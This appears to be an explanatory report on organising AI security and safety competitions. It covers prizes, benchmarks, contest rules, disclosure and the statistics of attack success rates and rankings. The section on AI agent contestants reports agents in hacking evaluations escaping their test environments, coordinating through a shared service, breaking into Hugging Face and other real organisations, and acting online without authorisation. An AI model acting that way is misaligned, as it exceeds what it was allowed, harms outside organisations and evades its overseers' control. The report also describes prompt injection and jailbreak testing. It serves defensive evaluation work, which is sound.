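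Chin and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the winning system, built a common framework that runs such systems on an ordinary machine and limits what they spend. They used it to find ten previously unknown bugs in eight projects. Diecks (2026) reports in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* that the total had reached 25 bugs in 16 projects by April 2026. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body within the Linux Foundation, now hosts the framework.

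DARPA and ARPA-H had also set aside $1.4 million for finalists who used their systems on real software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by the time this scheme ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux. DARPA paid out $830,000, or $10,000 per flaw. Companies that run critical infrastructure have been slower to adopt the systems. Theori had signed agreements with fewer than five of them, and one of its researchers blamed red tape and a reluctance to adopt new technology.

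Contests on real software also create work for the software's maintainers, who already receive many worthless AI-written bug reports. The curl project closed its reward scheme because of such reports. The organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge therefore had specialists check every real bug before reporting it. Woeste writes in *Hack to the Future* that the specialists reproduced all 27 candidates, but that some were not security problems by the projects' own standards. For instance, the Apache POI project, which makes document software, tells users to expect any kind of error when the software processes a file, so an input that only causes an error is not a flaw. Organisers can avoid some of these cases by giving entrants each project's threat model and making them check their findings against it.

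### SafeBench, a prize for benchmarks

The Center for AI Safety opened SafeBench, a competition for new benchmarks, in March 2024 with money from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder. It received nearly one hundred submissions, and eight winners shared $250,000, according to the center's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*. Four judges considered how clearly each benchmark assessed safety, how much good would come from progress on it, and how easy it was to carry out its measurements. For the three first prizes, they also emphasised whether a benchmark worked on the most advanced models and covered its subject broadly.

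| Winner | Prize | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | $50,000 | Whether a model can solve 40 professional-level hacking tasks |
| AgentDojo | $50,000 | Whether an agent stays useful and secure under prompt injection |
| BackdoorLLM | $50,000 | How easily attackers can plant backdoors in language models |
| CVE-Bench | $20,000 | Whether an agent can exploit 40 critical flaws in web applications |
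| JailBreakV | $20,000 | Whether a model that reads images resists 28,000 attempts to make it break its rules |
| Poser | $20,000 | Whether a method can tell honest models from ones that misbehave only when unlikely to be caught |
| SAD | $20,000 | What a model knows about itself and its situation |
| BioLP-bench | $20,000 | Whether a model can correct mistakes in biology lab protocols |

Entrants had to publish their code and data, except that the organisers decided case by case for benchmarks dealing with dangerous capabilities. Publishing a benchmark makes contamination more likely, so a future organiser could also ask entrants for a hidden set of test questions.

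### When a safety score only tracks capability

Entrants also had to separate safety from general capability. The argument for this rule is that a model may score better on a "safety" test just because it reads and reasons better, which would let its developer present ordinary progress as safety progress. *Safetywashing* (2024), which named the problem, compared safety benchmarks with general capability across dozens of models and found a strong correlation for many of the benchmarks.

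A simple model shows what the rule is after. Let $c_i$ be the general capability of model $i$ and $s_i$ its score on a safety test, and fit a line through many models:

$$s_i = \alpha + \beta c_i + u_i.$$

Suppose $\beta = 0.8$, and a new model scores 20 points higher than the old one on capability and 17 points higher on safety. The line predicts a 16-point safety gain without any particular work on safety. Only the remaining point, the change in $u_i$, could be evidence of such work, and it might be noise.

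The 16 points may still matter to users. *Safetywashing* accepts that more capable systems cause fewer random accidents, though they could do more harm in the wrong hands. An assistant that no longer deletes messages by mistake is safer, whatever the reason. The dispute is therefore partly about what a prize should pay for. A funder with limited money has little reason to reward progress that companies will make anyway, but a hospital choosing an assistant should care about the total.

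The correlation can also mislead. Developers with the most computing power may also spend the most on safety training, in which case the two scores would rise together even if they measured separate things. A property that tracks capability today may stop doing so in later models, and anyone who had dropped the test would not notice.

A low correlation with capability doesn't show that a benchmark is sound, since random numbers don't correlate with capability. Judges can use the rule to reject a poor benchmark, but they still need other evidence that a benchmark measures the harm it is named after. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, 2026) offers a checklist for designing sound safety benchmarks, and organisers could send out a checklist like this with the call for entries.

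Four of the SafeBench winners (Cybench, CVE-Bench, SAD and BioLP-bench) measure abilities directly. This can be compatible with the rule as long as nobody treats a high score as a good result. A model that solves more hacking tasks is more dangerous if misused, so developers can use the score to judge when they need stronger safeguards, but not whether those safeguards work.

### How AgentDojo scores security and usefulness together

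AgentDojo is a simulated environment for agents that use tools and read data from untrusted sources. The company Invariant Labs developed it with ETH Zurich. It contains 97 realistic tasks and 629 security cases, each pairing a user's task with an attacker's goal. In some cases, the user asks for help with a payment and the attacker plants text instructing the agent to send money elsewhere.

The benchmark gives three figures:

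- Usefulness without attack is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody interferes.
- Usefulness under attack is the share of security cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
- The attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the attacker's goal is met.

Suppose an agent completes 80% of tasks when nobody interferes. Under attack, it completes 60% of tasks without doing what the attacker wants, and the attacker succeeds in 25%. In the remaining 15%, the agent completes neither the user's task nor the attacker's, perhaps because the planted text confused it.

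As in the contests between attackers and defenders, the usefulness figures show which agents look secure only because they refuse everything or can't do the work. A developer can keep the model's capability roughly constant by running the same model with and without a defence, then see how much each figure changes.

Researchers can also add new tasks, defences and adaptive attacks to AgentDojo, so anyone who publishes a score should name the attacks behind it.

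### Small payments and computing time

Organisers can also pay for a benchmark one test scenario at a time. In 2026 AIM Intelligence, a Korean AI security company, and Korea's AI Safety Institute offered $50 for each scenario they accepted. At that rate, the SafeBench prize money would pay for 5,000 scenarios. Contributors risk an afternoon of work rather than a year, so people without a research budget can take part. But a flat rate encourages people to submit near-duplicates, as payment per break does in red teaming, and the organisers have to review every submission. A regional scheme, such as the 2026 Africa AI Safety Prize, can also reach people whom a worldwide contest would miss.

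The European Union has used contests to choose who builds large models. In its Large AI Grand Challenge of 2024, four small and medium-sized firms shared €1 million and eight million hours on European supercomputers. The Frontier AI Grand Challenge, which EUROPA won in June 2026, also awards computing time for building a model. Computing time is useful only for future work, so this kind of prize is closer to a competitive grant. Both contests support the development of new models, whereas SafeBench awarded prizes for ways to test models that others had built.

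### When a prize works better than a grant

With a grant, a funder picks a team and pays for its work in advance. With a prize, the funder describes the result and pays whoever achieves it. A team has a financial reason to enter if

$$pV + b > c,$$

where $p$ is its chance of winning, $V$ the prize, $b$ the value of everything else it gets from taking part, such as a publication or a reputation, and $c$ the cost of its entry.

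SafeBench drew about a hundred entries for $250,000 in prizes, so the average entrant could expect about $2,500, which can't have paid for many benchmarks. Cybench has 27 authors, who would get less than $2,000 each from its first prize. Most of the benefit must have come from $b$. The rules also allowed benchmarks already published since the contest opened, so some of the winners would probably have existed without it. The $250,000 may still have drawn attention to good work and encouraged authors to think about the capability rule, both of which have some value.

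The AI Cyber Challenge needed far more money because its entrants had to support whole engineering teams for two years. DARPA therefore paid in stages. Of the $29.5 million it announced in prizes, only $8.5 million depended on the result of the final. Another $14 million went to the seven finalists before the final, and the remaining $7 million was presumably paid earlier. Trail of Bits (2025), a small New York company, reports an early award of $1 million. The finalists also received free computing and model credits, so they did not need rich backers to compete in the last round. A single prize at the end would have suited large companies much better.

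A prize suits a funder who can recognise success but doesn't know who will achieve it or how. This was true of automatic repair in 2023. A DARPA office director recalls that the entrants themselves were sceptical about language models and expected traditional program analysis to win. A grant panel might well have shared that view, and might also have passed over Fuzzing Brain, an academic team that had AI write over 90% of its code and finished fourth.

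Because they were competing, though, all seven finalists separately built much the same tools for tracking spending, rebuilding software and testing patches. Chin and colleagues then had to build these tools again so that others could use the systems. A consortium with a grant could have built them once and shared them from the start. Zhang and colleagues also note that the contest gave teams little reason to invest in open models, because commercial ones were a safer way to score points.

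Prizes are a poor way to pay for maintenance. Winners earn nothing more for keeping a system running or correcting a benchmark's labels, even if the code is released. Organisers can budget for a maintenance grant after the contest and hold back part of the prize until someone outside the winning team has got the system working on a new machine.

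## Setting the rules, the platform and the safeguards

Before a contest opens, the organisers have to decide whether entrants will upload predictions, upload a program, or send messages to a model that the organisers host. This choice affects how much scoring costs, how entrants can cheat and how much of the test stays secret.

### Predictions, programs or queries

If entrants submit predictions, as in the VOC image contest, they download the test items, run their own systems on them and upload the results. Scoring takes little compute. However, a team can label the items by hand, and the items are no longer secret even if the correct answers are.

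If entrants submit a program, the organisers run it on items that no entrant has seen. Ustyuzhanin and Carlens add that organisers can then limit how much computing each entry uses and check entries against the rules. But the organisers have to pay for the computing and run strangers' programs, which might copy out the test data.

Queries are usually the only option when the target is a commercial model, because its developer won't hand over the model itself.

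| What entrants submit | Cost to the organiser | Main ways to cheat | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions | Low, since entrants do the computing | Labelling test items by hand | The correct answers |
| A program | Computing for every entry, plus staff to keep it running | Sending test items out over the network or through printed logs | Items and answers |
| Queries to a hosted model | Grows with every attempt | Opening several accounts, or fooling the judge | The model and its hidden instructions, until an attack extracts them |

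Ustyuzhanin and Carlens found that 317 of 367 contests in 2023 (86%) ran on third-party platforms. Codabench is free and offers shared processors for small jobs of up to 20 minutes, mostly for scoring predictions. Organisers who want to run code are expected to supply their own machines. Kaggle helps organisers design their contests, which Codabench does not. Kaggle also had over 16 million registered users at the time of the survey, compared with about 5,000 for Codabench, which now lists 48,736. Organisers can use Kaggle for free if they accept limits on metrics, prizes and publicity.

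Codabench also lets organisers score entries on their own machines, so the platform's owner does not see the test data. The 2024 survey did not find this feature on Kaggle. Google owns Kaggle and develops the Gemini models, so an organiser who wants to test Gemini against its rivals should ask about this feature before uploading a hidden test set.

### A rulebook from Stanford

AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition at NeurIPS 2026* is the rulebook of a contest run by a Stanford lab that studies AI measurement. Entrants write a program that predicts whether an AI system will answer a test question correctly, without running the system. A hospital that can run only a few trial questions could use such a program to estimate how a system would do on the rest.

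The contest uses the Brier score, the squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome: a forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the system succeeds and 0.64 if it fails. Lower is better, and a program that always predicts 50% scores 0.25. If the true probability is $p$ and the program predicts $q$, its expected score is

$$p(1-p) + (q-p)^2,$$

which is lowest when $q = p$. Entrants therefore gain nothing by exaggerating their confidence.

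For each pairing of an AI system with a benchmark, the platform scores the program six times, after revealing 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 real outcomes. With $B_n$ for the Brier score after $n$ outcomes, the final score is

$$\frac{B_0 + 2\,(B_1 + B_3 + B_7 + B_{15}) + B_{31}}{10}.$$

Half the weight falls on predictions made with at most three revealed outcomes, because the contest rewards getting by on little evidence.

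Several rules protect the test set. The platform runs submitted code on unreleased responses and hides its printed output. The code can't browse the web and can contact only approved services that run AI models. Question texts might still reach the companies behind those services, so an organiser with very sensitive items would have to block the services too. Each trial submission gets a fresh sample of at most 1,000 system–question pairs, while the final ranking uses one common sample. Teams may not try to identify the systems or benchmarks behind the anonymous labels in their feedback.

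To check what the scoring program can't, the organisers then rerun each team's chosen method and grade its code and technical report. They also expect teams to disclose their training data and any use of AI coding assistants. Teams must publish their code to be considered for a talk or poster. The chance to present is a strong incentive for academics but a weak one for companies, so a contest that depends on open code should also make its release a condition of any prize.

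Reviewing only the top entries keeps the workload manageable for judges. The NeurIPS EEG competition's *Final Leaderboard* reports that a 2025 contest on brain recordings received over 8,000 submissions, and that a jury reviewed the top entries and left the leading ranks unchanged. Organisers can also count the technical report towards the score. In the 2025 AI Challenge's *Challenge Results*, performance makes up 80% of the score and the quality of the technical report 20%.

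Authorship is worth settling at the same time. In the Stanford contest, each team writes its own report. In the 2023 invoice contest, the organisers and winners wrote a joint paper, which gave winners a publication and readers a single account of the methods. The rules for a joint paper should cover who qualifies as an author and whether authors can veto an unflattering account of their entry.

### What the Stanford contest has produced so far

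An earlier version of the contest opened in April 2026 with a deadline in August, according to AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Challenge is open* (2026). The NeurIPS version accepted code until 20 November, according to AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition is open*, although NeurIPS had advised organisers to finish by the end of October. Results are due at the conference's competition sessions on 11–12 December, which leaves about three weeks to rerun the code and grade the reports.

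One entrant has already published a score. Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, report 0.188 from their only online run, about 25% below the score for constant guessing. Their program never reads the questions. It starts from an expected success rate $m$ and, after $s$ successes in $n$ revealed outcomes, predicts

$$\frac{2m+s}{2+n}.$$

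For example, a prediction that starts at 50% rises to 78% after six successes in seven. The team had estimated its starting rates from 17.7 million public responses, but on the public development data these rates did no better than starting every prediction at 50% (0.2003 against 0.1996).

Nearly all the gain on those data therefore came from counting the revealed outcomes. An organiser who compares entries only with constant guessing could mistake that gain for insight into AI systems, so a counting program is a better baseline. Ergun and colleagues also point out that in some of the underlying tests, a 1 means an attack succeeded, whereas the contest's rules describe it as a correct answer. This difference in meaning doesn't affect the Brier score, but it would matter a lot to anyone using the predictions to choose a safe system.

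### Who may enter and who may win

The Stanford contest is open to anyone, in teams of up to six, and nobody may join two teams. Cash prizes need stricter rules. The Center for AI Safety's *Competition Terms* were written for a contest in which people submitted test questions and the data company Scale AI paid the prizes. They require entrants to be over 18, make winners responsible for their own taxes, and rule out awards to teams under sanctions or on US terrorist lists. Organisers should publish such limits before anyone starts work, so that no team learns only after winning that it cannot receive the prize. Organisers can still let ineligible people enter without a prize if the law allows it, but giving them free computing may raise the same legal problem as giving them money.

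Under the same terms, entrants must confirm that the work is their own and that they are not disclosing an employer's secrets. This matters in AI security because many of the best entrants work for the companies whose models are being attacked.

The terms also bar Scale AI's staff and the organisers from winning prizes. AIMS allows its organisers and their close collaborators to submit entries "for comparison". Such entries are useful baselines, but organisers know more about the test than anyone else, so they should list these entries separately and leave them out of the ranking. Judges should likewise take no part in judging entries from their colleagues or clients.

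Unequal access to compute is another source of unfairness. NeurIPS asks organisers to set limits or provide standard environments so that groups with less funding can compete. AIMS caps each run at eight hours and assigns the processors itself, but teams pay for their own development.

### Legal protection and personal data

Under the Center for AI Safety's terms, the organisers are not liable to entrants for damages. Entrants invited to attack a computer system need legal protection too. Under computer-misuse laws in countries such as the UK and the US, whether access is legal depends largely on whether the system's owner authorised it. The organisers should therefore list in the rules the systems that entrants may attack and the methods they may use, and promise not to take legal action against entrants who stay within these limits. They can make this promise only for their own systems.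 The model's developer and the company that hosts it have to agree separately, and nobody in the contest can authorise an attack on an outsider's systems.

Data protection is simplest if the organisers collect little personal data. AIMS collects names, affiliations, e-mail addresses and two usernames. Organisers need bank details and proof of identity only from winners. In the EU, attack logs are also personal data if someone can link them to a participant, and participants sometimes paste real names or messages into their attacks. It's best to use invented people in the scenarios, store identities apart from the logs, screen the logs before publishing them and set a date for deleting any data that isn't published.

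### Telling developers before the public

Entrants who find a fault in a product should report it privately, so that its developer can respond before criminals read about it. The rules need to specify who passes the report on, how quickly, and when the organisers may publish. Without a publication date, a developer can delay indefinitely. A common limit for ordinary software flaws is 90 days. A weakness in a language model may not be fully fixed by then, in which case the organisers can describe the type of attack and withhold the working examples. Attacks often work on several models, so the organisers may have to notify more than one company.

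Some affected parties are hard to reach. Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into three organisations during tests, and it notified them three days before publishing. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that two had not noticed the break-ins and that the company was still trying to reach the third. Anthropic withheld the organisations' names and most of the transcripts to protect them.

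Confidentiality clauses can hinder such warnings. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* reports that Anthropic, after criticism, let partners tell other firms, government agencies and open-source maintainers about flaws found with its Mythos model. Contest rules should include that exception from the start.

### When the contestant is an AI agent

In a growing number of contests, an AI agent carries out the attacks, either as an entry or as the system under test. Testers often remove a model's usual safeguards to find out what it can do, so the test environment has to contain it, and in 2026 test environments repeatedly failed to do so.

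OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the most serious case, in which models in an OpenAI hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The test environments had no direct internet access, but they could all reach a shared internal service that did. Agents that were supposed to work alone used this service to exchange messages and reach the internet.

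OpenAI had several chances to stop this. One of its teams saw agents using the internet without permission in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and the on-call staff let the evaluation continue. OpenAI rebuilt the shared service in early July and restarted the tests, but agents were back on the internet by 8 July and inside Hugging Face's systems by 11 July. The company began stopping the tests only on 19 July, after another alert.

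The choice of tasks contributed too. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Agents that got stuck usually looked for answers elsewhere rather than giving up.

Anthropic's models could reach the internet without breaking out of the test environment. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the environment. Some of the models mistook the real systems they found for part of the exercise. In one case, the invented target had the same name as a real website.

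Anthropic found the three break-ins, which involved six test runs, by reviewing 141,006 runs. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six. Reviewing a sample of transcripts afterwards, Anthropic's usual practice, is therefore a poor way to catch rare and serious events.

Meta then disclosed its own case, which also involved Irregular. The Record quotes Irregular's spokesperson as calling it the same environment problem, and ComplexDiscovery reports that Irregular also ran the environment in a separate case involving OpenAI's models. One supplier's mistake can affect several developers, so an organiser who hires a supplier should test the environment independently.

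Closing off the internet would not have suited every test. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access in a test, and it took unauthorised actions online. The institute found no resulting harm, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. Tests like this need someone to notice quickly when the agent goes beyond its task.

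### What developers and evaluators changed

Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the environment. It paused its cyber evaluations, moved high-risk ones to stronger isolation, and added a program that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked outside evaluators who test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to adopt the following practices, which suit contests equally well.

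1. Run the agent with no internet access by default and only one outside connection, to the model itself. Check this before every evaluation.
2. Have the model look for a way out under close supervision, with orders to stop and report if it finds one.
3. Confirm that every task has a solution.
4. List the permitted targets and actions in the prompt, as instructions. "You should not access the internet" still holds if someone has left a connection open, whereas "You do not have internet access" becomes false and may lead the model to treat real systems as simulated.
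5. Monitor the agent's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run, and end the run if it leaves the permitted area.

Organisers cannot easily confirm that every task has a solution when the aim is to find unknown flaws, as in parts of the AI Cyber Challenge. In such cases, they can let an agent report that it is stuck and stop, and score this no lower than a failed attempt. They can also test in advance how agents behave when a task has no permitted solution. Anthropic has added such a task, a deliberately misconfigured hacking exercise, to its pre-release tests.

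OpenAI says it is building more isolated environments, restricting internet access and spending more on monitoring its models' reasoning. Irregular told ComplexDiscovery that it was strengthening the security of its agent tests. These are the companies' own accounts, and it is too early to know how well the changes work against more capable models.

A contest that tests products can leave the models' safeguards on, which can reduce the risk of break-ins. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold in the set-up used for ChatGPT. A contest that tests what a model could do in the worst case cannot use that set-up.

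Organisers should also arrange for an outside review before anything goes wrong. OpenAI commissioned a review from the research groups METR and Redwood Research but, according to Fortune (2026), asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, which excluded the warnings in May and June. If the rules let reviewers choose the period, the organisation under review can't narrow it later.

### Checklist before opening

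| Safeguard | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| Run entries on hidden items, restrict the network and hide printed output | Entrants label the test by hand or copy it |
| Score a simple counting or guessing program alongside the entries | A trivial method looks like an advance |
| Rerun the top entries from the code that teams hand in | A team wins with a result that nobody can reproduce |
| List organisers' and sponsors' entries outside the ranking | Someone wins through inside knowledge |
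| Publish age, sanctions and tax rules before registration | A winner cannot legally receive the prize |
| Get written permission from the owner of every target system | An entrant faces legal action for an attack the organisers invited |
| Use invented people in scenarios and store identities apart from logs | Personal data are published along with the attacks |
| Notify affected developers privately and fix a publication date | Criminals learn of a fault first, or a developer delays for ever |
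| Test the agent's isolation before every evaluation | A connection that everyone believes closed is open |
| Confirm that tasks are solvable, or let agents give up | A stuck agent looks for answers in outside systems |
| State permitted targets and actions as instructions | An agent mistakes a real company for part of the exercise |
| Monitor runs live, and stop after an alert until someone has explained it | Staff see a warning and let the test continue |
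| Let outside reviewers choose which period to examine | A review misses the early warnings |

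## Reading the results: what a score or ranking supports

A result such as "0.5% of attacks succeeded" describes what happened in one contest, but readers usually want to know something broader, such as how likely an attack is to succeed against their own system next month, or whether the winner is really better than the runner-up.

### From one attempt to many

If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds is

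$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

At $p = 0.5\%$ this is about 5% after ten attempts and 39% after a hundred.

Real attempts are rarely independent. Attackers learn from their failures, which raises their chances, as Jain and colleagues showed in their experiment. But some tasks are much harder to attack than others, which lowers the share of tasks that attackers eventually break. Suppose attacks succeed 5% of the time on one task in ten and never on the rest. The average success rate is still 0.5%, but after a hundred attempts on each task, attackers will have broken just under 10% of the tasks, rather than the 39% expected if every attempt had the same 0.5% chance.

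The indirect prompt injection contest shows how large the second effect can be. Dziemian and colleagues report a 0.5% success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 over about 12,000 attempts on 37 scenarios, or about 324 per scenario if participants spread them evenly. The formula then predicts at least one success in about 30 scenarios, but participants succeeded in 13. A buyer who wants to know how often a persistent attacker gets through should therefore ask for results at several values of $k$, because they can't be calculated from the single-attempt average alone.

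Mixing up the two kinds of rate can also make an attack look better than it is. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examine Huang and colleagues' study of two jailbreaks (methods of getting a model to break its own rules). The new method succeeded on 89% of requests with 392 tries at each, while the older one succeeded on 31% when scored on a single reply per request. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

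Chouldechova and colleagues sent plain harmful requests, without a jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B up to 50 times each, at a setting that makes its replies more random. They got at least one success on 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but anyone who claims a new attack should show that it works better than repeating the plain request.

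### Sampling error, and what zero successes mean

If $n$ independent items give a rate $\hat p$, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

The malware detector DeepTrust caught 77.7% of 1,250 altered apps, a result with a margin of error of about ±2.3 points. Halving that margin would take four times as many apps.

When two systems face the same items, it's better to compare them only on the items where they disagree. On unaltered malware, DeepTrust caught 13 more apps than the DREBIN baseline. The difference is statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if the two detectors disagreed on fewer than about 44 apps. Readers can check this if organisers publish results item by item.

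The formula gives intervals that are too narrow when items come in clusters. Dziemian and colleagues report a success rate of 4.82% against tool-using agents, with an interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. An interval that wide is roughly right for 90,000 independent attempts, but at most 464 people made the attempts. If each person made $m$ attempts and the correlation between two attempts by the same person is $\rho$, the interval should be wider by a factor of $\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$. With $m = 194$ and $\rho = 0.02$, the margin grows from 0.14 points to about 0.3. The true correction is probably larger, since a few people made most of the attempts.

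If no attack succeeds, the formula gives a margin of zero, which is clearly wrong. The highest success rate that is still compatible with $n$ failures in a row, at 95% confidence, solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, which gives roughly

$$p = \frac{3}{n}.$$

A defence that stops all 100 planted instructions in a test could still let through up to 3% of similar ones. At that rate, a user who receives 20 such instructions a month would face a 46% chance each month that at least one works. To lower the upper bound from 3% to 0.1%, the defence would have to stop 3,000 attempts out of 3,000. Even then, the bound covers only attacks like those in the test.

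### When the judge is wrong

An automated judge makes two kinds of mistake. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, $t$ the share of real successes that the judge accepts and $f$ the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. The expected reported rate is

$$r = t\alpha + f(1-\alpha).$$

Suppose that participants make 10,000 attempts, of which 50 succeed, and that the judge accepts $t = 90\%$ of successes and $f = 2\%$ of failures. It accepts 45 of the successes and 199 of the 9,950 failures. The organiser reports a success rate of 2.44%, almost five times the true 0.5%, and about four out of five "successful attacks" in the collection don't work. This happens even though the judge accepts only 2% of failures, because there are 199 failures for every success.

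Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend an old correction from medical screening. People label a sample of cases that the judge has also scored, which gives estimates of $t$ and $f$, and the organiser solves the equation for the true rate:

$$\alpha = \frac{r-f}{t-f}.$$

In the example this gives $(0.0244-0.02)/(0.9-0.02) = 0.5\%$, as it should.

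The accuracy of the correction depends on the audit. If people label 500 failed attempts and find that the judge accepted 10 of them, the estimate of $f$ is 2% with a margin of about 1.2 points. The corrected success rate could then be anything from zero to almost 2%. Lee and colleagues propose labelling a small pilot sample first, then using the rest of the labelling budget on either successes or failures, whichever contribute more to the uncertainty. When successes are rare, failures usually contribute more.

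When a contest has few successes, people can check the results more simply. They read all 244 accepted attempts and find the 45 real successes, then read a random 1,000 of the 9,756 rejected attempts. If they find no missed successes in that sample, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 29 among all the rejected attempts. The true success rate is then between 0.45% and 0.74%, assuming the readers make no mistakes.

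Judge error can also create a difference between systems where none exists. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. Most of its mistakes on the first system are successful attacks it misses, while most on the second are failed attacks it counts as successes, so the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. As evidence that this can happen in practice, they cite a finding that judges often mistook Claude 2.1's unusual way of behaving safely for harm, an error they rarely made with other models.

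Each model therefore needs its own audit. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that applying one set of error rates to several models can make the worse model look better, with high apparent confidence. Separate audits take more work, but a shared audit can be more misleading than no audit.

### Why rates from different contests don't compare

Attack success rates from two contests often measure different quantities, so they can't be compared directly, even with larger samples. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing a new drug's two-year survival rate with the old drug's three-year rate.

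Effort is the most obvious difference between contests. Participants in Gray Swan's second contest made far more attempts each than those in Stormrae's. Skill also matters, and the results can depend on very few people. Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of near-identical attacks that worked across several scenarios and models, and four of the groups each came from a single person. Without those four people, the published rates would probably have been lower. Incentives determine whether participants try risky ideas or repeat safe ones. Each contest defines success in its own way, and in Gray Swan's second contest the agent also had to hide what it did.

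Settings that look minor can also affect a score. The organisers of that contest turned off step-by-step reasoning ("thinking") for most models so that models without it would not be at a disadvantage. When they later reran the collected attacks on Kimi K2, 30% succeeded with thinking on and 35% with it off. A model's entry date also matters. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* warns that OpenAI's o3 entered the 2025 contest late, which may have inflated the success rate of attacks against it, presumably because participants already knew which attacks worked.

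Comparisons between models within one contest are more reliable. In the indirect prompt injection contest, most models faced between 130 and 160 different attackers, and the attack success rate showed no clear relation to the number of attackers. The ranking of the models also stayed largely stable as attempts accumulated. Dziemian and colleagues therefore trust the ranking more than the success rates, which they warn against reading as measures of security in real use.

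An organiser can compare results across two contests by entering one unchanged model or defence in both, as LLMail-Inject did with its original text classifier. If this reference system does much worse the second time, the attackers have probably improved. The comparison helps only if the rules stay the same, and even then a new attack may affect the reference system more than the other systems.

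### Would the same team win again?

The usual way to check a ranking is the bootstrap. A program draws 500 items at random from a 500-item test, allowing repeats, so some items appear more than once and others not at all. It rescores every entry on this set and records the ranking. After thousands of rounds, the organiser can estimate how often each team would have won with a slightly different test.

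In *Competitions in AI*, Fawcett, Vallati and colleagues (2023) redrew the test problems and ranked the entrants again 10,000 times for each of 17 competition tracks. In the main track of a 2016 contest for programs that solve logic problems, the official winner came first in only 38% of the redraws, and 16 of the 29 entrants came first at least once. For 36 of the 500 problems, removing that problem alone changed the order of the top three. When Fawcett and colleagues grouped entrants whose differences could easily be due to chance, 17 entrants tied for first place.

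Rankings in medical imaging contests have been little more reliable. *Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care* (2018) covers 2015 contests in which programs outlined structures in medical scans. The winner reliably stayed first in 21%, 11% or 9% of the tasks, depending on the metric. For language models, *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) found that the last-placed model stayed last in 99% of redraws, while the four in the middle kept their exact places in only 27% to 48%.

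Some rankings are much steadier. In the main localisation track of the 2015 ImageNet contest, which had 62 entries, Fawcett and colleagues could remove any one of the 1,000 image categories without changing the top ten. *LNQ 2023 challenge* (2024) reports that the winner of a contest on measuring lymph nodes stayed first in all 1,000 redraws. On the search leaderboards in *MS MARCO* (2021), with 5,793 queries, the top entry never fell below third place. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) reports that, in a preliminary run of its 899-question test of language models, the leader stayed first in at least 94% of redraws with half the questions. But the same analysis could not distinguish between models less than about two points apart.

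The stability of a ranking depends on how large the gaps between entrants' scores are compared with the sampling error. That is hard to know in advance, so organisers should run the bootstrap before they announce a winner. This takes little extra work because it needs no new runs. In a contest with human attackers, they should resample the attackers as well as the tasks.

The winner's score also tends to be too high. Suppose ten teams submit detectors that each catch exactly 80% of malware, and the organisers test each one on its own sample of 1,250 apps. The best score will be about 81.7% on average, by luck alone. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) calls this the winner's curse. It proposes correcting scores for this bias, reporting a range of possible ranks for each model, and placing models whose ranges share a common rank in the same tier. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (2026), which covers a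 contest on detecting false statements by models that read images, already publishes such ranges. Among the top English entries, the probability that a team would outrank the next one down was only 0.32 to 0.45.

A ranking can stay the same in every bootstrap redraw and still depend on how the organisers ran the test. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reran cybersecurity benchmarks for language models with a standardised procedure, and some models moved by six or seven places. Each of the 35 moves of three places or more kept its direction in at least 97.7% of redraws. The bootstrap measures only sampling variation, so organisers also need to vary the prompts and the scoring program and check whether the order holds.

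### Nine criticisms from the Joint Research Centre

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* is a review by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. It covers about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024 that criticise AI benchmarks, and sorts the criticisms into nine groups. The replies in the last column answer these criticisms only partly, at best.

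| Problem | An example from the review | What organisers can do |
|---|---|---|
| Poor data collection and documentation | A program seemed to recognise collapsed lungs but was detecting the chest drains used to treat them | Document the data, remove such clues and test again |
| Scores that don't measure what they claim to | Fairness benchmarks left "stereotype" undefined | Define the harm before writing the items |
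| Neglect of social context | Benchmarks were missing for the tasks that doctors most wanted help with | Ask future users which decisions they face |
| Narrow scope | Most tests use English text and run once | Add languages, images and sound, and repeat the runs |
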